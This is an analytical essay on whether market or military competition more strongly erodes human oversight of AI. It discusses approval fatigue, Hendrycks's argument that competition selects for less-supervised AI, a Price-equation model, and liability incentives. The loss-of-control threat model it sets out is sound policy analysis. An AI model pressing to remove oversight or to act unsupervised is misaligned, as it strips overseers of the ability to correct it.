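# How Market and Battlefield Competition Differ in Their Pressure on Human Oversight of AI

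## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's ability to approve, watch, stop or review what an AI system does, with enough time and information to change the outcome. Companies and armed forces both rely on it, and both face competitors who may do without it. A company whose software acts without waiting for an employee may serve customers sooner and save a salary, and an army whose drones fire without waiting for an operator may strike first. Once one side does this, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether the pressure to give up oversight is stronger in the market, where firms compete for customers and capital, or on the battlefield, where armed forces fight or prepare to fight.

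Given comparable AI systems, is a firm or a military more likely to stop supervising them? The systems need to be comparable because "AI" covers so many things. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists under "military AI" alone software that sifts intelligence, software that nominates targets, weapons that guide themselves over the last stretch, swarms, logistics planners and office tools, and warns that a criticism of one kind may not apply to another. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a ship's missile defence differ in far more than their setting. A fairer comparison would pair a coding assistant at a bank with the same assistant at a defence ministry, or high-speed share trading with missile defence, both of which act faster than a person can follow. The military side of the comparison should also include more than weapons in the narrow sense. *Defining Autonomy* (2026),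 from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system.

### Four forms of oversight

Under approval before action, which engineers often call "human in the loop", the system cannot act until a person agrees. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code over many steps, are an everyday civilian example because they ask the user's permission as they go. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives nuclear weapons as a military example. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to the President's decisions to start or end the use of these weapons.

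Under supervision with a veto ("human on the loop"), the system acts unless a person stops it. A driver who switches on a car's automated steering and keeps watching the road is supervising in this sense. A naval example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US warships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, as Horowitz explains, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on a mode that engages them automatically. The operator then has little chance to veto individual engagements, so most of the human judgement goes into the decision to turn the mode on. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that automated air and missile defence is a narrow domain in which people cannot be in the loop at all.

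Review afterwards means people examine what a system has done and change how it works next time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with an AI tool that flags bleeding in head scans. Militaries do something similar when they investigate civilian deaths. Research of this kind attributed about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Those incidents predate today's targeting software, but the same kind of inquiry could cover it. Review scales well, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it detects harm to individuals late and needs a record of what the system did as well as what it predicted.

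Testing before use puts the human decision earliest. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices this way. Much depends on the quality of the test. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing but didn't help in practice. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons requires two extra rounds of senior review for some autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding.

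*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues against ranking these forms from strict to lax with approval at the top. An approver is a necessary part of making each decision, whereas a supervisor stands outside the process and corrects it. A supervisor who really monitors may oversee better than an approver who approves without checking. Narayanan and Kapoor call approval of every action an extreme form of control. They write that in most settings it removes so much of the benefit of automation that either the approver becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe product wins in the market. A bank that replaces a thousand reflexive approvals a day with one alert supervisor, a stop button and a weekly audit may well have more oversight than before.

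So a move from approval to supervision is not in itself a loss. Those interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that approval is today's default, and many expected a shift to supervision as confidence grows. The exception was a defence-surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and rules out the shift regardless of what the technology can do. One project proves little about armed forces in general, but it shows that a military system can be held to a stricter form of oversight than other systems.

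### What counts as dropping oversight

An organisation drops oversight when a person who could have changed an outcome no longer can. Oversight can also be dropped in part. A firm that stops approving and monitoring an AI's actions but still audits them afterwards keeps some oversight, though very little over irreversible harms such as deaths.

Sometimes the change is open and takes one click. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, gave his own example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Horowitz. His coding agent kept asking him to press "2" to grant permission. He got tired of this and found a setting that accepts every request automatically. He said it had been "totally fine so far" and was far more efficient. The saved time was reason enough for him to switch, without pressure from a competitor.

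Oversight can also be lost less visibly, while a person is still approving what the AI does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how users of AI agents confirm one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, a state known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and long reliance on automation wears away the skills needed to spot mistakes. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), such approval "supplies no oversight at all".

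*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work for four requirements that offer one way to tell a real overseer from a nominal one: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. The user who confirms an unread request has the power, since the button works, but lacks the knowledge. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

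Soldiers can end up in the same position for different reasons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that short decision windows and the habit of trusting machines turn battlefield supervision into rubber-stamping. Information can also become outdated between a decision and its effect. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Current US definitions don't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. If it does, it acts on approval the commander gave for a situation that no longer exists.

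Organisations also have reasons to overstate how much oversight they keep. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes a regulation that excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave developers an incentive to claim a human in the loop and leave the details vague. Such a claim is therefore weak evidence of oversight, whether on the market or the battlefield. Better evidence would be how many seconds a reviewer has for each decision, how often reviewers refuse, and whether anyone checks a sample of the approvals for rubber-stamping, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends.

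Two situations can be mistaken for a loss of human oversight. In the first, an organisation owns a system that can act alone but chooses not to run it that way, as the Navy normally does with the Phalanx. In the second, someone fires a weapon that cannot be recalled. Horowitz gives the example of a 1980s radar-guided missile. The pilot judges that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and then launches the missile, which finds and destroys a radar without human control. Armed forces have accepted this for decades, so they start with less supervision during the action than many civilian users of AI do. A fair test of competitive pressure therefore has to compare how far oversight in each setting moves from its own starting point.

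### Rival answers

Narayanan and Kapoor give the usual account of the market. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and because safety concerns and regulation slow adoption most where errors would do the most harm. They predict that market forces will keep people in control, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They do not think that firms are careful by nature. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all raced to the bottom on safety, which Narayanan and Kapoor say was possible because others bore the cost. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear it.

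The essay's passage on arms races "explicitly exclude[s] military AI" from its analysis because the subject involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own that would need deeper treatment. The essay later calls military AI an area of concern, but it makes no finding about whether armed forces are quicker, slower or more reckless than firms. The closest it comes to a comparison is an analogy with nuclear technology. There was a race to build nuclear weapons but no equivalent race in nuclear power, where accidents hurt the country that had them and provoked a backlash at home.

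Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, addresses the exempted case in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (March 2026). He argues that the forces that slow AI adoption in civilian life are weaker in the military and sometimes speed adoption instead. He names market accountability, exposure to liability, regulatory scrutiny and outside validation, and attributes the difference to three features of military institutions.

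Sullivan starts with incentives. A profitable company hesitates to replace a process that works, and a doctor who follows an untested AI tool risks a lawsuit. War rewards even a marginal gain in speed or precision, and because commanders cannot know what an adversary's AI will do, they plan for the worst and treat delay as a danger. Fast-track and classified procurement then removes much of the waiting. Sullivan's main evidence is the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which declares that "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy also orders a review of resources for exercises and experiments that fail to make meaningful use of AI. This is the clearest example of feedback that punishes caution, because a unit that holds back on AI now risks losing money.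 Sullivan sees no private-sector counterpart. A chief executive can issue a similar order, but it binds only one firm, and competitors can still wait.

Sullivan also argues that the consequences of military errors fall largely outside the institution that makes the decision, on taxpayers, soldiers and civilians in the war zone, whereas a firm loses its own money and reputation when its product fails. His final argument is that secrecy makes military failures harder to detect. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and rejected applicants sue when a hiring tool discriminates. On a battlefield, even those who ordered a strike often don't know exactly who was hit, and officers face pressure to report success. Classification keeps the data from independent researchers, and legal doctrines such as the state secrets privilege can keep failures out of court. Sullivan concludes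 that governments can't just extend civilian AI rules to armed forces, and that legal limits have to be built in at the design stage.

The opposing view is that commanders want to control their forces and that armed forces change slowly. Horowitz told Schneider that nobody wants weapons to work more than the people whose lives depend on them, and that this makes militaries conservative about unreliable ones. He worried more about senior leaders trusting an AI dashboard too much. Scharre reports a strong belief among senior US officers that humans should stay in the loop, but he thinks that what works in battle will ultimately decide the matter. Two other positions do not align with either side. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks holds that competition of any kind favours systems with less human control. The political scientist Jon Lindsay holds that automation depends on stable institutions,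 which war seldom provides.

### Adoption and oversight

Much of this evidence concerns how fast organisations adopt AI rather than whether they keep overseeing it. An organisation adopts a system when it decides to use it, and loses oversight if people then become less able to control the system in use.

How fast a military adopts AI is a separate question from how much control people keep over it. By Sullivan's account, the Pentagon has given advanced AI tools to millions of personnel. That is very fast adoption, but an officer who reads and corrects a drafted memo before sending it still approves what goes out. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. That pace suggests the department is eager for autonomy, but it doesn't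 yet show who will be able to stop the weapons. Automated defences like the Phalanx have been around for over forty years and, according to Scharre, have seen little use in their automatic modes in conflict, yet a crew that switches one on gives up nearly all control over individual shots.

Civilian fields vary just as much in how quickly they adopt AI and how much human oversight they keep. Hospitals have been slow to adopt it, and in those that have, a clinician often still reads the scans. Programmers took up coding agents quickly, and some, like Schneider, soon switched off the permission prompts.

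Horowitz's case for military caution needs to be read as carefully as Sullivan's case for military haste. An army that takes ten years to accept a weapon may then operate it with hardly any supervision, because the long trials have persuaded everyone that it works.

Adopting AI puts pressure on oversight because each new system sends more proposals to the people who must judge them, and reviewers tend to rubber-stamp proposals as the number rises. If a military headquarters or a claims department doubles its flow of AI recommendations without adding staff to review them, its reviewers have half as much time for each one, even if the written rules on human approval stay the same.

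## What competition selects for, and how strongly

Overloaded reviewers can lose control of an AI system even in an organisation without rivals. Competition adds another danger, because an organisation that keeps enough reviewers may lose ground to one that doesn't. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks described this as natural selection.

Hendrycks started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. He thinks AI meets all three, since developers make many different systems, build new ones out of old ones, and imitate those that succeed.

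In his account, people give up control gradually. At first they check an AI's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, they drop the checks to save time, and then they set vaguer tasks. For example, after a year of getting good advertisements from detailed instructions, a firm finds it quicker to ask for a new campaign and leave the details to the AI. The AI needs wider powers to carry out vaguer tasks, such as access to bank accounts or authority to hire staff. Companies and countries that hold back lose to those that go ahead, so competition spreads the systems that need the least supervision.

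Hendrycks makes this argument about corporations and militaries together. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes him as writing that "the driving force will be competition, be it economic or national". But his examples for the two work differently. For companies, he imagines a clothing maker that insists on hand looms while its competitors use industrial ones, and goes out of business. For militaries, he imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AI more autonomy, and certain defeat if they refrain while the enemy goes ahead. Oversight falls in both cases, but the market example requires careful organisations to fail, while the military example only requires leaders to become afraid enough to change their policy, and they remain in charge of the same army.

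Hendrycks does not compare how often each of these happens in markets and on the battlefield, but he says selection is intense when systems change quickly, they vary widely, and economic or international competition is fierce. Applying this to firms and armies requires distinguishing rivals that disappear from those that survive but change their approach.

### Measuring the pressure

George Price published an equation in 1970 that makes this separation. It divides any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change within individuals, and it holds for companies as well as for animals. With human oversight as the trait, it reads:

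Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the oversight one organisation keeps, on a scale from 0 (nobody can change what the AI does) to 1 (somebody always can). z̄ is the average of z across all rivals, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round of competition to the next.
- w is an organisation's competitive success, measured as its size after the round divided by its size before. A value of 1.1 means growth of 10%, and 0 means that the organisation is gone. w̄ is the average of w.
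- Δz is the change an organisation makes in its own oversight during the round.
- E(wΔz) is the average, across all rivals, of each one's change multiplied by its success.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success and oversight: the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is negative when organisations with more oversight do worse.

The first term measures selection pressure, or how much better organisations with less oversight survive and grow than those with more. The second term measures adaptation, the deliberate changes organisations make to their own oversight.

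In an invented example, three rivals of equal size have oversight (z) of 1, 0.5 and 0 and success (w) of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so those with less oversight grow slightly more. Average success is 1.0 and average oversight is 0.5. The average of w times z is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.467. Subtracting 1.0 × 0.5 gives a covariance of −0.033, so selection lowers average oversight by 0.033 in one round.

Now suppose the unsupervised rival has to pay for the harm its system causes, and this cuts its success from 1.1 to 0.9. Average success falls to 0.933, the covariance is zero, and selection no longer favours anyone.

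Suppose instead that it loses nothing from the harm, and that the two supervised rivals each cut their oversight by 0.2 to keep up. The selection term is still −0.033. The adaptation term is (0.9 × −0.2 + 1.0 × −0.2 + 0)/3, or about −0.127.

| Invented case | Selection | Adaptation | New average oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less oversight brings growth | −0.033 | 0 | 0.467 |
| The unsupervised rival pays for harm | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
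| Less oversight brings growth, and the others copy | −0.033 | −0.127 | 0.340 |
| The unsupervised rival pays for harm, but the others copy anyway | 0 | −0.136 | 0.364 |

With these numbers, copying reduces oversight almost four times as much as selection does. Ten rounds of selection alone would lower the average from 0.5 to about 0.22, while two rounds with copying would lower it to 0.19. In the last row, rivals see a competitor's speed before they see its costs, so they cut their oversight for an advantage that doesn't exist.

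The equation is true by arithmetic, so it can't show whether unsupervised rivals grow faster, but it does show what evidence would. A high death rate among organisations is not enough, because deaths that fall equally on careful and careless rivals leave the covariance at zero. Rivals must also differ in how much oversight they keep. If a law holds every bank to the same level, selection between banks cannot lower it. When a defence ministry orders all its units to use more AI, as the Pentagon did in the strategy Sullivan describes, any oversight lost that way is due to adaptation rather than selection.

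### How often firms close and states disappear

About half of new American businesses close within five years. Of the private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013, 79.6% were still operating after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2019, 51.6% were open five years later (Axios, 2025). Only 18% of those that opened in March 1994 were still open 23 years later, and the survivors' average workforce grew from 9.1 people in 1995 to 22.7 in 2017 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2018). Businesses therefore vary a great deal in fitness, Price's w, and selection requires such variation.

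Turnover varies by industry. In the information sector, which includes software publishing, 29.1% of establishments lasted ten years, compared with 35.7% in health care and 45.7% in utilities. If selection does weaken oversight, it does so through turnover, and software companies have more turnover than power companies.

*The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) explains that an establishment is usually a single place of business, and one firm may own many. A bank that shuts a branch adds a closure to these statistics but keeps the same policy towards its AI. Businesses also close because the rent goes up or the owner retires. The survival figures show how much selection there could be, but not whether the firms that closed had supervised their software more closely than the firms that stayed open.

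States rarely disappear. *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on Knowt about an article by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, lists 50 state deaths between 1816 and 1992. Of these, 35 were violent, or about one every five years worldwide. In the United States alone, 310,000 business establishments died in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Summary* (2026).

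The states that died were also not generally those that fought less efficiently. *State Death*, Fazal's book on two centuries of invasion and occupation, concludes that survival depended mainly on political geography and changing norms about conquest. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die, and the link between a state's power and its survival was tenuous. Buying faster weapons doesn't change a country's location. Since 1945, a norm against conquest, which Fazal credits largely to the United States, has mostly ended violent takeovers. Fazal writes in a later article that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested that norm more severely than anything since the Second World War.

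Losing a war doesn't reliably remove an army's habits either, if the army survives. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) points out that the highly advanced US military failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. A less well-armed side can be more determined. The US armed forces survived all three wars, so their technology and their policies on using it were not tested by the threat of closure that an unprofitable company faces.

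Markets can select among whole organisations far more strongly than war can. Selection among states is close to nil, although fear of defeat can still make a government adapt.

### Products, weapons and units

Competition removes products as well as whole organisations. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, the Microsoft browser that once dominated the web. Users left as it grew slower and less compatible with websites, and Microsoft released the final version in 2022. Its successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. One can describe this as selection among browsers, since one design died out and another spread, or as adaptation by Microsoft, which replaced its own design with a rival's and kept making browsers.

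With AI, too, the same change can be described as selection or as adaptation. If a bank replaces its cautious claims software with a competitor's faster product, the faster product has been selected and the bank has adapted. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies constantly take ideas from each other's products, much more than animals take genes from other species. This borrowing mixes the lines of descent, so natural selection describes the process less well. It also means that a way of working with less oversight can spread through an industry without any firm closing.

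Weapon designs can change faster in an active war than most consumer products do. Lindsay observes that both sides in Ukraine use drones for attrition. An army that uses up drones in large numbers has frequent chances to change the design, and it doesn't reorder models that fail. If the enemy jams the radio link between drone and operator, a model that must wait for approval may fail where one that picks its own target succeeds. Over many orders, the share of supervised drones would then fall, even though no commander meant to abolish supervision. The unsupervised model's advantage would shrink or reverse if it struck decoys or its own side's trucks.

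Military units change in a similar way. A unit that loses most of its soldiers takes in replacements, who learn from whoever is left, and neighbouring units copy what seems to have worked. Armed forces do not publish survival tables for drones and infantry companies, as the Bureau does for shops, so we can only infer how strong this selection is. It must also differ greatly between weapons, since a ship's crew may keep the same Phalanx gun for years without using it in combat.

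Outside active war, a design's fate depends mostly on what its buyers think of it. The Pentagon's review of exercises that neglect AI would act through budgets, raising w for units that adopt AI and lowering it for those that don't, regardless of how either would perform in combat. A start-up funded by investors can face similar selection, but it usually has to find paying customers eventually.

### Whether war leaves room for automation

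Competition can favour a weapon that acts alone only if the weapon works. Lindsay doubts that many will, for reasons that have more to do with institutions than engineering. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning automates prediction, which for him includes filling in any missing information, such as labelling an image or translating a sentence. Prediction is useful only with good data and clear judgement about what one wants, so these become more valuable as prediction becomes easier, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

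Commerce supplies the data and stable conditions that automation needs. A ride-hailing company can automate routing and billing because maps follow standard formats and it has records of past trips and passenger demand. Contracts, courts and technical standards maintain that stability. Wars, by contrast, are rare, so AI systems have few examples to learn from. Enemies lie and change their methods, and politicians on the same side disagree about what the war is for.

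Lindsay checks this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave for work that suits machine learning. The task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, have large sets of digital examples and give clear feedback on success. It shouldn't depend on long reasoning from common sense, on a detailed explanation of each decision or on physical dexterity. It should also change little over time and tolerate some error. Combat does badly on nearly all of these conditions. Even on the static fronts of the First World War, each side kept changing its methods in response to the other's innovations.

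Lindsay presents tolerance for error as the one condition that war meets fairly easily. Commanders accept that some bombs will miss and some civilians will die, although they tolerate far less error in a hostage rescue or in anything nuclear. This tolerance is bad for human oversight, because an organisation that can live with a system's mistakes has less reason to pay someone to catch them.

His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Reagan administration research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he believed that nobody could make the software trustworthy before its first use. He observed that military software became reliable through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam debugging notes covered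 the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas was also troubled by colleagues who told him they knew the software couldn't be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. Support like theirs can keep a military system funded even if it doesn't work.

Lindsay therefore expects automation to go furthest in the parts of military life that most resemble peace, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He also expects it to create work for people, who must supply the data, repair the systems and decide what to do with the predictions. He and the economist Avi Goldfarb argued in 2022 that AI makes humans more important in war, and Lindsay repeated the point in 2024 in light of the war in Ukraine.

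The sociologist Anthony King reaches a similar conclusion in *AI, Automation, and War*. He interviewed 123 insiders in the military and technology sectors of the US, Britain and Israel, according to Jacobin's review of the book, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*. He found that armed forces use AI mainly to process data at a scale and speed beyond human capacity, to support decisions about planning, targeting and cyber operations. King does not expect these tools to replace commanders or combatants, and he thinks the popular phrase "human-machine teaming" wrongly puts software on an equal footing with people.

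Some 2026 developments fit both accounts. The Pentagon's mass distribution of AI tools is the kind of office automation that Lindsay said would come first. Automated missile defence also fits, since its inputs and goal are clear. Other developments fit less well. Lindsay wrote in 2023 that the AI then attracting attention automated only prediction, whereas coding agents also act. He joked that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be, but Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command suggests that US defence leaders disagree. A new command shows what they intend, but it may still disappoint. Lindsay predicted that each success of commercial AI would raise military hopes and spending, whether or not the weapons met those hopes.

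King's interviews also have limits, because they record only what people in three countries' defence establishments said about roughly the past decade, and those countries don't include Ukraine or Russia. His finding that AI mostly supports human decisions is good evidence against the idea that robots run armies, but weaker evidence that humans remain in control, since an officer who rubber-stamps a list of targets still formally decides. Jacobin concludes, more darkly, that corporate software is reshaping war while keeping just enough procedural human control to deflect responsibility.

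Lindsay claims that AI makes people more important, but being important to a system does not always mean having control over it. An automated targeting system needs technicians to clean its data and engineers to repair its servers, but they may not be able to stop a strike. An army can therefore employ more people to support its AI even as the number who can change what it does falls.

Lindsay and King give good reasons to think that war limits how much armed forces can automate well, but neither shows that commanders feel less pressure to try. Where conditions are stable enough for automation to work, as in a supply depot or a personnel office, the military setting offers no special protection for oversight, and the situation is much like that in a civilian office.

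### Breeding and natural selection

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks has chosen the wrong comparison from biology. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding does too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, whereas the results of breeding depend on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich note that, at the time of writing, people decided which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They therefore consider AI a domesticated species for now, and see no reason why competition between its breeders must make it selfish or power-seeking.

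Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines publish their safety records because passengers care about them, and an airline that cuts corners on safety may go out of business. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, costly settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics once predicted that rival suppliers would sacrifice safety to build cheap reactors quickly. In both cases, Boudry and Friederich argue, competition favours safety provided that customers want it and that regulation and liability penalise companies that neglect it.

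Boudry and Friederich also consider whether AI differs from aircraft and reactors in ways that would spoil the comparison. AI has many more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known kinds of failure, and its makers understand its inner workings far less well. They reply to the second worry that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. The farmers still chose which plants to breed, although a new potato variety occasionally turned out to be poisonous.

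Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He writes that people who select AI systems under competition seldom choose what they would ideally want, and instead choose whatever keeps them in business or in the fight. If an executive would prefer a closely supervised system but buys an unsupervised one because every competitor has, calling the executive a breeder makes little difference. Hendrycks concludes that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful here.

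Boudry and Friederich make the stronger case about selfishness, which doesn't follow merely from the fact that products compete. But an obedient system can still work without supervision, like a sheepdog that herds a flock out of the farmer's sight. Breeders who want to save labour may well select for both obedience and the ability to work unsupervised. Good behaviour can even hasten the loss of oversight, since in Hendrycks's account people stop checking because months have gone by without a mistake. The domestication objection therefore leaves his claim about human oversight mostly intact, but it adds that the strength of the pressure depends on who does the choosing and what they want.

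In the market, the choosers include some of the people a failure would hurt. A passenger can avoid an airline, a hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool, and a regulator can keep either from operating. On the battlefield, officials and commanders choose, and civilians near the target have no say. The commanders' and officials' own troops may suffer if a weapon malfunctions, but they are also looking for an advantage over an enemy. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated doesn't mean safe. In their example, an armed force keeps improving and selecting the most lethal AI systems, so the systems become more lethal even though people fully control the breeding.

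## Who pays for errors: liability and customer feedback

In the hypothetical market of three rivals, paying for harm was enough to cancel the advantage of the rival that used AI without human supervision. Whether real firms and armed forces pay that much depends on the courts, their customers and who gets hurt.

### When a reviewer is worth the cost

Suppose an AI system proposes an action, and a person checks it before it takes effect.

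- c is the cost of one review, including any cost of waiting for it.
- p is the chance that a proposal would cause harm.
- r is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer catches.
- L is what the deployer, the organisation using the system, itself pays for each harmful error that gets through.

Without a reviewer, errors cost the deployer p·L per action on average. With one, they cost (1 − r)·p·L, plus c for the review. The deployer therefore saves money by keeping the reviewer if

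c < r·p·L

Say a review costs $2, one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. Preventing one harmful error then takes 20,000 reviews and costs $40,000. The reviewer is worth the money only if each error would cost the deployer more than $40,000.

L can be far smaller than the harm. If an error does $1 million of damage but victims recover only 3% of it on average, because few of them find out what happened or can afford to sue, then L is $30,000 and the other $970,000 is an externalised cost. Each $2 review prevents $50 of expected harm but only $1.50 of expected liability, so the deployer saves 50 cents per action by dismissing the reviewer.

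As AI makes fewer harmful proposals, L must be larger to justify keeping a reviewer. If only one proposal in a million is harmful, the break-even L in the same example rises from $40,000 to $4 million. A deployer may then reasonably drop the reviewer, unless the rare errors that remain are also the worst ones.

The delay caused by human approval can matter more than the approver's wages. A minute's delay makes almost no difference to a refunds department, but a ship under missile attack could be lost in that time. In the fastest kinds of combat, c is so high that no realistic L would justify requiring approval before action. Most military decisions allow more time, and for those the comparison with firms depends largely on L.

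### Judgments and settlements against firms

In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a crash involving Autopilot, its automated driving aid. In 2019 George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending to look for his dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

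Awards this large can justify a great deal of oversight even if they are rare. If one harmful error in 6,000 led to such an award and the others cost nothing, L would still be about $40,000.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, but the company's appeal is now before a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the $42.6 million in compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief on the same day, objecting that the verdict imposes a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court agrees, carmakers would face less risk of liability for being only as careful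 as their competitors.

McGee was also exercising supervision with a veto over the car, at least in name, and the jurors held Tesla only 33% responsible. A supervisor who isn't watching can still take much of the blame. Liability can therefore give a firm a reason to keep a person nominally in charge without giving that person the means to prevent harm.

Companies that make chatbots have faced many more lawsuits but no comparable verdict. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, searched federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general and found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The only substantive ruling came in May 2025, when a judge let a mother pursue most of her claims over her son's death against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Character.AI later settled without a finding of fault.

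AI companies still face new lawsuits. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in separate but coordinated cases. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued the company by June. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have refused to let chatbot makers use Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. AI companies therefore have fewer defences than social media companies had, and their lawyers have to plan for damages that no court has yet awarded.

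The European Union is about to make such claims easier. Its Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan. It therefore raises L much more for a maker of medical software than for a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers.

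### Why firms can still pay too little

A company can't pay more than it has. Character.AI, once worth a billion dollars, went bankrupt in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions both the lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious trouble earning revenue. Whatever its cause, bankruptcy limits what victims can collect. If a start-up with $20 million in assets risks causing $500 million of harm, its L for that disaster is at most $20 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for young companies, which also have the most to gain from moving fast.

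Insurance can raise or lower the incentive to keep a reviewer. A fully insured firm pays a premium instead of L, so if the premium is the same with or without a reviewer, the firm saves nothing by keeping one. An insurer that inspects its clients' oversight and charges careless ones more would restore the incentive. Some American insurers are instead withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm without cover has to pay for harm itself, which makes a reviewer more attractive. But if the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the victims are not fully compensated, because no insurer makes up the difference.

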